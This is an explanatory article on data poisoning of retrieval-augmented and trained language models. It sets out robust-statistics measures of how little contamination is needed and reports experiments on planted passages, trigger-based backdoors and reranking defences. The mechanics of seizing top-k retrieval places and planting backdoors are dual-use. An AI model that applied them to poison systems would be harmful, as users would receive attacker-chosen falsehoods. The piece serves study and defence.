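# How small a contaminated fraction can capture retrieval-augmented and trained AI systems

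## What does it mean for a little bad data to capture an AI system?

Data poisoning is an attack on an AI system through the material it learns from or looks things up in. Without breaking into anything, the attacker writes or alters some documents or training examples, which change the system's output once it takes them in. Language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, are vulnerable because they use far more text than anyone can check, much of it from the public web. An attacker will only ever control a tiny fraction of that text, so the question is how small the fraction can be and still determine the output.

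A single web page can be enough to capture an AI system. A BBC journalist named Germain put invented facts about himself on a blog, and ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google's search results repeated them as true, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). The blog called him a champion hot dog eater. Futurism reported that the chatbots picked this up in less than 24 hours, though Anthropic's Claude did not, and Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped giving the planted answer. Presumably nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, so there were no accurate pages on the subject to compete with the blog. In an experiment described by Southern (2026) in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools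 cite. Four tools cited it within a week, while posts on other topics mostly had no effect. Neither case is a controlled measurement, but they suggest that the other documents available on a topic matter at least as much as the number of bad ones.

In both cases the systems retrieved the bad text while answering. Bad data can also enter earlier, during training. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an article on firms that sell placement in chatbot answers, Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warns against treating all cases as the same and says one has to ask whether the problem arose during training or while the model was gathering material for an answer.

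### From a document collection to an answer

A system that looks things up usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They wanted to combine the knowledge in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with an index that people can inspect and replace without retraining the model.

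Lewis and colleagues split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. An encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, processed every passage in advance. When a user asks a question, a second encoder turns it into an embedding of the same length, and the system scores each passage by how well its embedding matches the question's. The language model then receives the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10. Their model processed the passages one at a time and combined the resulting probabilities, but in the systems that later attacks target, the model usually receives all k passages at once as one long context.

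Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, write the pipeline in one line:

$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

Here q is the question, K the collection, R_k the retriever that returns k passages, G the language model and a the answer. The collection affects the answer only through the k passages that R_k returns. An honest document can help only by ranking among those k, where it takes a place that a planted passage might have had and gives the model competing evidence. Honest documents that rank lower don't affect the answer, however many there are.

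An attacker's planted passage must therefore meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The passage must rank among the top-k results for the target question, and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

The model does not depend entirely on what it retrieves, either. In one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, using knowledge stored in its weights. A planted passage may therefore have to overcome what the model learned in training as well as the uncontaminated passages retrieved with it.

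### From training examples to behaviour

The weights get their values in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it scraped from the internet. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, such as instructions paired with good answers, to turn it into an assistant. Both stages use outside data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less well than the feasibility of tampering with web data.

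Training proceeds by gradient steps. The software draws a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts each one (the loss), and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the batch's average loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Here θ denotes the weights, η the step size, B the number of examples in the batch, and ℓ the loss on example z_i. A poisoned example, one that an attacker wrote or altered, enters the sum like any other, and training has no ranking step to keep it out. Deleting the example afterwards does not undo its effect, because the weights have already changed.

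Most attackers of this kind want the damage to stay hidden until they activate it. A backdoor is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a string or some other feature. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to 2017 work on image classifiers, where a small patch in the corner of a picture was enough to force the wrong label. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger and the model behaves normally without it.

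One number cannot describe a backdoor. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German when a prompt contained a trigger. They recorded the attack success rate (ASR), which here is the share of triggered prompts at which the model switched. A model that answered everything in German would have a perfect ASR but a useless backdoor. They also recorded clean accuracy, the share of ordinary prompts at which the model did not switch, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts with a similar-looking but different string.

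### Capture and mere damage

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 and an attacker wants a RAG system to give the year as 1938. The attacker has captured the system on that question if it answers 1938, but has only degraded it if it answers 1925 or declines to answer. The attack success rate should count only the captured answers, and Zou and colleagues define it this way, as the share of target questions that get the attacker's chosen answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues count a success whenever the response contains the wrong answer as a string, so their method would also count a reply that mentioned 1938 in order to reject it.

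Bad data can degrade a system without capturing it. Zou and colleagues discuss earlier work in which planted strings of random characters were retrieved for many kinds of questions but could not steer the model to any particular answer. For attacks on training data, NIST distinguishes availability attacks, which lower a model's performance across the board, from integrity attacks, which make it behave as the attacker wants. According to *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), availability attacks often require changes to a large proportion of the training data, while targeted and backdoor attacks generally require changes to a smaller share. A plausible reason is that an attack on all behaviour has to outweigh clean data everywhere, whereas an attack on one question only has to outweigh the clean data relevant to that question, and there may be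 little of it.

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested most heavily falls between the categories. It makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears. The attacker chooses the behaviour and when it occurs, though not the particular words, so it makes sense to count this as an undemanding form of capture. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, cautions that earlier work found it harder to plant behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails.

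The amount of bad data an attacker needs also depends on how many inputs they want to affect. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, distinguishes attacks on a specific set of inputs from attacks that can affect any input. Zou and colleagues plant five texts for each question, so an attacker targeting a hundred questions would need five hundred texts. *UniC-RAG* (2025) studies attackers who need fewer texts because each one serves a whole group of questions. A backdoor affects every prompt that contains its trigger, but someone has to insert the trigger into the prompt.

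### A fraction of what?

The contamination fraction is the number of poisoned items divided by the number of all items, so it depends on which items are counted. Five planted passages in a collection of one million make up 0.0005% of the collection. If a retriever returns the top five passages and the planted ones rank highest for the target question, they make up 100% of the passages the model receives. For almost every other question, the fraction is zero.

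The context share is the fraction of the top-k retrieved passages that the attacker planted, and it can change independently of the fraction planted in the whole collection. If k is 5 and only two of the attacker's five passages are retrieved, the context share falls from 100% to 40%, but the collection fraction stays the same. If the operator raises k to 50, the five passages can fill at most a tenth of the context. Doubling the collection by adding unrelated passages halves the collection fraction without changing the context share.

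This is close to a real experiment. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, or roughly 0.0002% of the collection for any one question, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The result is less surprising than the small fraction suggests, because an attacker might need to fill only five places among the retrieved texts.

Something similar can happen in training. If a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples includes 250 poisoned ones, all carrying a trigger that appears in none of the clean examples, the poisoned examples make up 0.25% of the set but 100% of the examples that contain the trigger. The 99,750 clean examples teach the model nothing directly about how to respond to it. With batches of 32 examples and a single pass through the data, as in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, about 240 of the 3,125 batches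 would contain a poisoned example. Most of those would contain only one, which would contribute one of the 32 terms in the sum that updates the weights. That is about 3% of the terms, over ten times the poisoned examples' share of the whole set.

Even after the denominator is settled, the contaminated fraction depends on whether it is counted in documents or tokens. The 250 documents that sufficed in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues came to 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. The number of tokens can also grow while the number of documents stays the same, since, as Anthropic remarks, an attacker sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer. Published papers also mix up the units. An earlier study estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia before a snapshot for training. Zou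 and colleagues report that figure as a share of documents, while Souly and colleagues report it as a share of tokens.

### The capture threshold and the attacker's powers

A count is safer than a percentage. Call the capture threshold the smallest number of poisoned items that makes the system give the attacker's chosen output at a stated rate. If ASR(m) is the attack success rate with m poisoned items and τ the rate one cares about, then

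$$m^*(\tau) = \min\{m : \mathrm{ASR}(m) \ge \tau\}$$

The closest established notion is efficiency, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines as the relation between how much data an attacker must poison and how well the attack succeeds. The threshold is one point on the curve relating the two.

Experiments seldom find the exact number of poisoned items an attack needs. If an attack fails with 100 items and succeeds with 250, its threshold lies between those numbers. A cleverer attacker might need fewer items, so a successful experiment gives only an upper limit on what the best attacker needs. A failed experiment proves little, and establishing a lower limit requires a certificate, which is a proof that the output cannot change if at most a stated number of items is poisoned.

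Any such number also depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Most work on RAG lets the attacker add documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues allow exactly one, of at most 100 words, because a person may well be able to edit one public paragraph or get one page indexed but not coordinate many such changes. Other attackers replace existing content, by editing a Wikipedia article or, as NIST describes, by buying expired web domains that a published dataset still links to.

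An attacker who can replace honest items needs fewer bad items than one who can only add them. Against ten honest items and a simple majority rule, an attacker who can only add needs eleven, while one who can replace needs six, because each replacement also removes an honest item. In RAG, an attacker can replace honest passages in the context by adding documents to the collection. The top-k has a fixed number of places, so an added document that ranks high enough pushes an honest passage out.

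Fendley and colleagues found that almost all of the literature deals with attackers who insert or substitute data, and they call deletion understudied. Deletion could matter a good deal where honest evidence is thin. If only one passage in the million gives the bridge's true date, an attacker who can delete it leaves nothing to contradict the planted passages. Fendley and colleagues also distinguish model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure or supplies a model that is already poisoned. Counting bad data items is a poor way to measure the threat from an attacker with that much control.

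What the attacker knows also matters, but the usual labels are loose, so two papers can both report a black-box result while assuming different attackers. NIST uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for minimal knowledge, possibly with the ability to send queries and see the replies. Zou and colleagues assume a weaker black-box attacker, who cannot see the collection or query the retriever or the language model. Their white-box attacker knows the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a publicly available retriever, but has no access to the language model.

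Robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, assumes a more powerful attacker than any of these. Its breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value when the attacker places the bad points wherever they do the most harm. The influence function instead measures the rate at which an output changes when one data point receives an infinitesimal weight.

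## How much contamination can an estimate withstand?

Robust statistics began with faulty measurements rather than attackers. Someone has a set of readings, most of them sound, and wants a single number from them, although a few may be typing errors or come from a broken instrument. Peter Huber gave this problem its standard form in 1964, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992). In his contamination model, the data come from a mixture:

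$$F_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H$$

Here F is the distribution of the good data, H is the distribution of the bad data, and ε is the contamination fraction, the share of all the data that is bad. The statistician assumes a shape for F, typically the normal bell curve, but knows little about H. A guarantee therefore has to hold for the worst possible H, so a theory of careless mistakes can also be used against deliberate corruption.

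### Three estimates from ten numbers

Suppose ten documents give the length of a bridge, in metres, as 96, 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. The mean and the median are both 100. For an even count, the median is the average of the two middle numbers. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the numbers at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 20% at each end removes 96, 97, 103 and 104, and the trimmed mean is also 100.

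If an attacker replaces 104 with 10,000, the mean rises to 1,089.6, and a larger false number could raise it without limit. The median and the trimmed mean stay at 100.

The breakdown point turns this difference into a number. Frank Hampel introduced it for whole distributions in his 1968 thesis and a 1971 paper, and David Donoho and Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, restate the 1983 definition for an attacker who replaces data. If T is the estimate, x a sample of n items and x′ any sample that results from altering at most m of them, then

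$$\varepsilon^*_{\text{replace}} = \min\Big\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{x'} |T(x') - T(x)| = \infty\Big\}$$

For an attacker who can only add items, let y be any m added items. The denominator then grows with the attack:

$$\varepsilon^*_{\text{add}} = \min\Big\{\frac{m}{n+m} : \sup_{y} |T(x \cup y) - T(x)| = \infty\Big\}$$

For the ten bridge lengths, the results are:

| Estimate | Breakdown by replacement | Breakdown by addition | Largest error with one replacement fewer |
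|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/10 | 1/11 | 0 m |
| 20% trimmed mean | 3/10 | 3/13 | 1.7 m |
| Median | 5/10 | 10/20 | 3.5 m |

The trimmed mean discards the two largest numbers, so it removes two huge false lengths but includes a third in the average. The median stays within the range of the true lengths until a huge false length becomes one of the two middle numbers, which takes five replacements or ten additions. The contaminated fraction is one half in both cases, even though the attacker needs twice as many false lengths when adding numbers as when replacing them.

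An estimate that has not broken down can still be wrong. If an attacker replaces the four lowest lengths with huge ones, the two middle values become 103 and 104, so the median becomes 103.5.

The mean's breakdown point in a sample of n values is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the median's as ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, so it stays at about one half.

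### The pull of a single point

The influence function deals with one bad point of tiny weight. It treats the estimate T as a function of the whole distribution and mixes in a little of δ_z, the distribution with all its mass at the value z:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

The influence curve is essentially a first derivative, and Hampel used it in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) to study robustness to small changes.

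If a distribution has mean μ and a fraction ε of it is replaced by contamination at the value z, the contaminated mean is (1−ε)μ + εz. The mean shifts by ε(z−μ). Dividing by ε gives the influence, z−μ, which grows without limit as z moves away from μ.

Let M be the median of the clean data and f(M) the density of the clean data at M, and suppose z lies far above M. Half of the total mass must lie below the new median M′, and all of that half is clean, so (1−ε)F(M′) = 1/2. For small ε, this makes F(M′) about 1/2 + ε/2, so the median moves up by about ε/(2f(M)). Dividing by ε gives an influence of 1/(2f(M)), which is the same whether the false length is 200 metres or 10,000. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, the influence is about 1.25. It is larger when few clean values lie near the median.

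The influence of a point on the 20% trimmed mean rises with z and then levels off, at 1.40 for the same normal data. It does not drop to zero, because an extreme false value is discarded in place of a fairly extreme good value, which stays in the average. By this measure the trimmed mean is almost as robust as the median. But in large samples, bad data can move the trimmed mean arbitrarily far once they exceed 20% of the sample, while the median withstands up to 50%.

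There are also compromises that discard nothing. Huber's 1964 estimators lie between the mean and the median. They choose T so that the pulls of all the points cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - T) = 0$$

T is the mean if ψ(r) = r, so that a point's pull equals its distance, and the median if ψ(r) is the sign of r, so that every point pulls equally hard. In Huber's compromise, the pull grows with distance up to a cutoff and then stays constant. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that symmetric rules of this kind have a breakdown point of one half whenever ψ never decreases and is bounded, which caps each point's pull.

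### From small contamination to collapse

A derivative describes what happens near zero contamination. In his published reply to Davies and Gather, Hampel recalled that he had always wanted a companion to the influence function that would show how far the linear approximation remained useful. The simplest candidate was the distance to the nearest pole, the place where the error becomes infinite, and this became the breakdown point. The maximum-bias curve joins the two:

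$$b(\varepsilon) = \sup_H \big|T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H\big) - T(F)\big|$$

The maximum bias curve gives the largest error that a fraction ε of bad data can cause. For well-behaved estimates, its slope at zero is the largest absolute value of the influence function, and the curve goes to infinity at the breakdown point. For the mean, it is infinite at every ε above zero.

For the median of normal data, the worst H puts all the bad data far out on one side. The equation for M′ above then gives b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))), where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a position on it. In standard deviations of the clean data:

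| Contamination | Largest error of the median | Linear approximation from the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 0.61 |

Hampel's rule of thumb is that linear extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it. This slightly overstates the accuracy for the median, which has a breakdown point of 50%. The approximation underestimates the true error by about 13% at 12.5% contamination and about 27% at 25% contamination. Near 50% it is useless, because it keeps rising at a constant rate while the true error goes to infinity.

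### Why one half is the usual ceiling

No translation-equivariant estimate has a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimate is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every number adds the same constant to the estimate, as it does for the mean, the median and the trimmed mean. Davies and Gather prove a general theorem, but the bridge-length example is enough to show why it holds.

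Raising the five highest lengths by 1,000 metres gives sample A, which has five lengths between 96 and 100 and five between 1,100 and 1,104. Subtracting 1,000 from every number in A gives sample B, in which the five raised lengths are back at their original values and the other five are around −900. Each sample differs from the original in only five numbers. Because the estimate is translation-equivariant, its values for A and B are exactly 1,000 apart, so at least one of them is 500 or more away from the original estimate. Using a million instead of 1,000 makes the error at least 500,000. So no translation-equivariant estimate can withstand the replacement of five numbers in ten.

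People often justify the ceiling by saying that if most of the data are bad, nobody can tell the good from the bad. David Tyler, another statistician who replied to the paper, agreed with Davies and Gather that this argument seems to make sense only where there is a symmetry such as translation. Without one, a breakdown point of 1 is easy to reach. If engineers know that the bridge is between 50 and 200 metres long, they can keep any estimate within that range, and no amount of bad data will move it outside.

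The main dispute in the replies was whether that counts as robustness. Xuming He distrusted claims of a breakdown point of 1 and preferred to think of breakdown as the point where an estimate becomes totally uninformative or unusable. Marc Genton and André Lucas tried to make this precise by defining breakdown as the point where an estimate no longer depends on the good data in a useful way. Davies and Gather answered that the size of the error had to matter, and gave the example of an insurer who must by law assume a life expectancy of 75. That figure ignores the data entirely, but the insurer can tolerate it, whereas a figure of 65 would be ruinous.

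The ceiling also assumes an attacker who imitates the good data. In sample A, the false lengths are an exact copy of five good ones, shifted upward. Davies and Gather show that if the copy is slightly inexact, some equivariant estimates no longer break down at that sample, although the median still does. Tyler discussed estimates in which a point's influence falls to zero when it is far away. These can withstand a majority of bad data if the bad data are more scattered than the good. But in his simulation, where 80% of the data followed a normal distribution centred on 0 and 20% clustered tightly around 5, a version with a narrow cutoff settled on the 20%. An attacker's items can therefore outweigh a larger number of honest items if the attacker's agree closely and the honest ones vary.

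Many quantities in AI systems, such as embeddings and gradients, are long lists of numbers. The geometric median extends the median to them by choosing the point with the smallest total distance to the data:

$$T(x) = \arg\min_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert$$

Every item pulls on the geometric median equally hard, however far away it is. If a minority of the items moves far off, the combined pull of the rest keeps the estimate close to them. Davies and Gather note that the geometric median reaches the one-half ceiling. However, the estimate can depend on the units, because stretching one axis of the data does not necessarily stretch the estimate by the same factor.

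Requiring an estimate to follow every such stretch can lower the ceiling. Suppose the data form three equal clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, the estimate must be at the centre. If an attacker pulls one cluster away from the other two along the triangle's axis, the new triangle is a stretched copy of the old one, so the estimate must move with it. An attacker who controls one third of the data can therefore move the estimate arbitrarily far. In k dimensions, the ceiling for some samples is only 1/(k+1).

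### When the output cannot go to infinity

A language model gives one of a finite number of answers and assigns each a probability between 0 and 1. Contamination can't move a probability by more than 1, so under the original definition the system never breaks down, even if the attacker dictates every answer. A definition for AI systems therefore has to replace "arbitrarily far from the clean value" with "equal to the attacker's choice".

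Davies and Gather came close to this in their response to Tyler, who had pointed out that their theory needs unbounded distances. If D is the ordinary distance and θ₀ a value that counts as breakdown, they measure the distance between two outputs as

$$D_{\theta_0}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \left| \frac{1}{D(\theta_1, \theta_0)} - \frac{1}{D(\theta_2, \theta_0)} \right|$$

With the clean output θ₁ held fixed, this goes to infinity exactly when the contaminated output θ₂ approaches θ₀. They had in mind extreme values such as a correlation of 1, but θ₀ can just as well be the attacker's answer. For a finite sample and a target a, the corresponding count is

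$$m_a(T, x) = \min\{m : T(x') = a \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } m \text{ items altered}\}$$

This is a worst-case version of the capture threshold. It has no success rate because T is a fixed rule and the attacker chooses the best possible items.

The number of values an attacker must replace depends on the target. Making the median bridge length 101 metres takes two replacements, 103 takes four, and 110 takes five. The breakdown point describes only distant targets, and a nearby false answer can take far fewer replacements. A single replacement can move the mean to any of these three lengths, unless the operator limits what a document can contribute. If the system rejects lengths outside 70 to 130 metres, a mean of 110 takes four replacements, since three can raise it only to 109.9.

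When answers are discrete, the contamination a system can withstand depends on the gap between the correct answer and the attacker's. Suppose that, without poison, a model gives the correct year, 1932, a probability of 0.55 and the attacker's year, 1938, a probability of 0.45, and always outputs the likelier one. Shifting slightly more than 0.05 of probability from 1932 to 1938 changes the output. If the system instead votes over passages it reads separately, as a later section describes, the gap is a number of votes.

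The proof of the one-half ceiling does not carry over directly to yes-or-no votes, because it relies on adding a large number to the data. Davies and Gather (2006), in *Addendum to the discussion of “Breakdown and groups”*, dealt with a similar problem for compass directions, where no error can exceed 180 degrees. They defined breakdown as the point where the estimate is no longer well defined, and showed that a finite group of k symmetries gives a ceiling of (k−1)/k. For directions k is 2, so the ceiling is again one half. A yes-or-no vote has a comparable symmetry, because swapping the labels swaps the result, and it has no defined winner at a tie. But one half is only the maximum it can withstand. If the clean votes are split six to four, changing one vote produces a tie.

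Classical breakdown points can depend on the clean data in the same way. The median absolute deviation measures spread as the median of the numbers' distances from their own median. For eleven distinct numbers, its breakdown point is 5/11. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven in which the value 1.3 occurs five times. Changing one other number to 1.3 gives six of the eleven the same value, so the measured spread falls to zero. That counts as breakdown for a measure of spread, so the breakdown point for this sample is 1/11. An AI system's capture threshold can likewise vary from one question to the next.

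### Training a network to ignore outliers

The original definition does apply to a regression network, a neural network whose output is a number with no fixed limits, such as a predicted price. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, derived breakdown points for two ways of training one. The usual way is least squares, which minimises the average squared residual, a residual being the difference between the recorded response and the network's prediction. Their alternative minimises a β-divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the data and the assumed model. For normally distributed errors, the β-divergence multiplies the pull of example i by the weight

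$$w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\, r_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where r_i is the residual and σ the noise level, which the method estimates as well. With β = 0.5, an example two noise levels away from the prediction keeps 37% of its weight, and one five noise levels away keeps 0.2%. With β = 0, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to least squares.

Ghosh and Jana proved that the breakdown point is zero for least squares and one half for every β above 0 and up to 1. Breakdown here means that the predictions at the training inputs, or the estimated noise level, go to infinity. Their definition considers contamination only up to 50%, so one half is the highest possible value.

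The theorem assumes that the network can represent the true relationship and that the assumed error distribution is correct. It applies to the exact minimum of the loss, but the training algorithm is only guaranteed to converge to points where the slope is zero, which may not be the minimum. The method was also tested on simulated data from seven known functions, with up to 30% of the examples randomly corrupted and networks of 16 to 10,351 weights. Its predictions were usually more stable than those of existing robust methods, but these networks are much smaller than language models, and random corruption is milder than a planned attack.

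The attacker in the theorem can change responses but not inputs. Training on absolute instead of squared residuals, the counterpart of using a median, limits the influence of a false response. But Ghosh and Jana cite earlier work showing that this method has a breakdown point of zero when the data can include extreme inputs.

The theorem also requires the false responses to move to infinity, where the weights remove them. An attacker who wants a believable wrong answer would keep the false responses close to the truth, and with β = 0.5 an example one noise level from the truth still has 78% of its weight. Finally, the theorem assumes the same contamination fraction at every input. A backdoor attack breaks that assumption because the poison can make up all the examples that contain the trigger, far above the one half the theorem covers.

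## How many planted documents does it take to fill a search result?

A retriever returns only the k highest-scoring passages, and genuine passages on other subjects score too low to be included. They therefore don't dilute planted passages the way genuine values in a mean dilute false ones.

The maximum is the simple estimate closest to a retriever. If an attacker replaces one of the ten bridge lengths with 10,000, the largest length becomes 10,000 whatever the other nine are. An attacker who replaces k of N numbers can raise the k-th largest without limit, so its breakdown point is k/N. The median is roughly the case where k is N/2, which gives a breakdown point of one half. For a retriever that takes the top 5 of a million passages, the breakdown point is 0.0005%.

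### How planted passages take places

Suppose the honest passages have scores h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … and the m planted ones have scores p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_m. Leaving ties aside, the top-k contains at least j planted passages exactly when no more than k−j honest passages score higher than the j-th planted one. That is the condition

$$p_j > h_{k-j+1}$$

A single planted passage gets in by outscoring the k-th honest one. Filling every place is harder, because it takes k planted passages that all outscore the best honest one. If the condition holds for j = min(m, k), the planted passages take as many places as they possibly can, and the context share is

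$$c = \frac{\min(m,k)}{k}$$

Say k is 5 and the best honest passages score 0.90, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.75. Three planted passages that score 0.78 all outrank the fourth and fifth honest ones, but only two fit in the top five, so the context share is 40%. If they score 0.81 instead, all three fit and the share is 60%.

To fill a share c of the top k results, an attacker needs about ck passages, regardless of the collection's size N. Those passages make up about ck/N of the collection. Filling half of a top-10 therefore takes five passages, which are 0.0005% of a collection of a million passages and 0.000005% of a collection of a hundred million.

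Collection size can still matter indirectly, because more documents on the same subject may raise the scores that a planted passage has to exceed. Unrelated documents have little effect, though they can shift scores slightly when the scoring rule gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

A search often returns few relevant passages for a question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 50 questions through an uncontaminated system and had a language model judge the top five passages for each. For most questions, it judged fewer than three to be relevant. They argue that planting five texts per question, as PoisonedRAG does, takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice, and their own attack plants one. Whether one is enough depends on how the model answering the question treats it alongside the other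 passages, which the next section covers.

### A jump at the cut-off

The share of the context that one planted passage takes depends on its score t in an all-or-nothing way:

$$c(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < h_k \\ 1/k & \text{if } t > h_k \end{cases}$$

The slope of this function is zero on both sides of the cut-off and undefined at the cut-off. A measure of small changes, such as an influence function, therefore assigns zero influence both to a passage in place k+1 and to one in place one million. But slightly rewording the question or raising k by one could bring the passage in place k+1 into the context at full strength. An operator who tests a retriever and finds no effect has therefore learned little about how close it is to failing.

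Suppose a collection has N clean texts, the system retrieves the top k for each question, and every planted passage scores highly enough on the targeted question to be retrieved ahead of them. If ε is the number of planted passages divided by N, their share of the retrieved context is εN/k, until it reaches 1. The PoisonedRAG experiment had 2,681,468 clean texts, so with the top 5 retrieved, the planted share of the context is about 536,000 times ε, up to that limit.

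### Tests on fixed collections

The best-known demonstration is PoisonedRAG, from early 2024. Zou and colleagues presented it as the first attack of its kind and tested it on three sets of questions and eight language models of the time, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. They planted five texts per question, exactly the number the formula requires to fill a top-5 result. However, the attacker knew each target question in advance and could tailor every text to it.

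Someone who wants to influence search results on a whole subject cannot know every question users will ask. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested attacks under this limit on nine widely used dense retrievers, which rank passages by their embeddings. Planted passages about a chosen concept often ranked highly even though they made up less than 0.0001% of the collection, or fewer than ten passages in ten million. Some retrievers were more susceptible than others. The attack takes a lot of computation, and filtering out text that does not read fluently can hinder it.

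Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, provide a more direct check on the formula because they measured only what the retriever returned. They used 300 questions on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific documents, and 323 on NFCorpus, which has 3,633. In one condition they planted only five documents, all aimed at a single question. In another they planted five for every question. The table gives the results for a retriever that merges a keyword ranking with a semantic one and returns ten documents.

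| Collection | Planted documents | Share of the collection | Planted documents in the top ten, on average | Questions with a relevant document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0 | 0% | 0 | 66.3% |
| SciFact | 5 | 0.10% | 5.00 | 54.7% |
| SciFact | 1,500 | 22.45% | 6.34 | 41.0% |
| NFCorpus | 0 | 0% | 0 | 62.2% |
| NFCorpus | 5 | 0.14% | 4.22 | 55.1% |
| NFCorpus | 1,615 | 30.77% | 6.22 | 52.0% |

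On SciFact, five planted documents took half of the ten places, as expected. On NFCorpus they took fewer, because some scored below the cut-off. The fraction of the collection that is planted is a poor guide to how many places planted documents will take. The third row has 300 times as many planted documents as the second, but they took only 1.3 more places per question, because nearly all of the extra ones were about other subjects.

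On SciFact, a single planted document was enough to reach the top ten for every question. Increasing the number to five didn't change that, but it lowered the share of questions that still had a relevant document in the top ten from 64.7% to 54.7%. Even when planted documents filled half the context, most questions that started with a relevant document there still had at least one.

In these tests the attacker knew the full question. Sung and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only some of its words. On the 162 SciFact questions with at least eight significant words, an attacker who knew two of them, chosen at random, got a document into the top ten 39.5% of the time. An attacker who knew four succeeded 89.5% of the time. Two words worked far more often on NFCorpus, but questions there average only about two and a half significant words, so that result is weak evidence about attackers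 with partial knowledge.

When the attacker knew the question, a small pretrained dense retriever ranked at least one planted document in its top ten for about 99% or more of the questions in both collections.

### What chunking and reranking change

Many working systems cut documents into short pieces, called chunks, and rank those instead of whole documents. They then reorder the candidate chunks with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together. Only the best few chunks go to the language model.

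*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three published attacks on a simple pipeline and on one with both additions. With GPT-4o answering questions from the Natural Questions set, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% on the simple pipeline to 13% on the fuller one. The rates for two later attacks also fell, from 90% to 15% for The RAG Paradox and from 94% to 32% for Joint-GCG. The pattern was similar across three question sets and six language models, and PoisonedRAG never succeeded more than 17% of the time on the fuller pipeline.

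This is partly because splitting a document into chunks can separate the text that made it rank highly from the rest. Nie and colleagues divided the retrieval score of a planted document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was about 0.3 for all three attacks, and they estimate that a chunk needs about 0.7 to survive reranking. Their main comparison introduces chunking and reranking at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributes. Chunking does not affect a planted text that fits into one chunk.

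The high success rates of these three attacks therefore depended on simple pipelines. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* and Sung and colleagues also measured retrieval without this kind of reranker. Their results show which documents reach the candidate list, and a reranker may still remove many of them.

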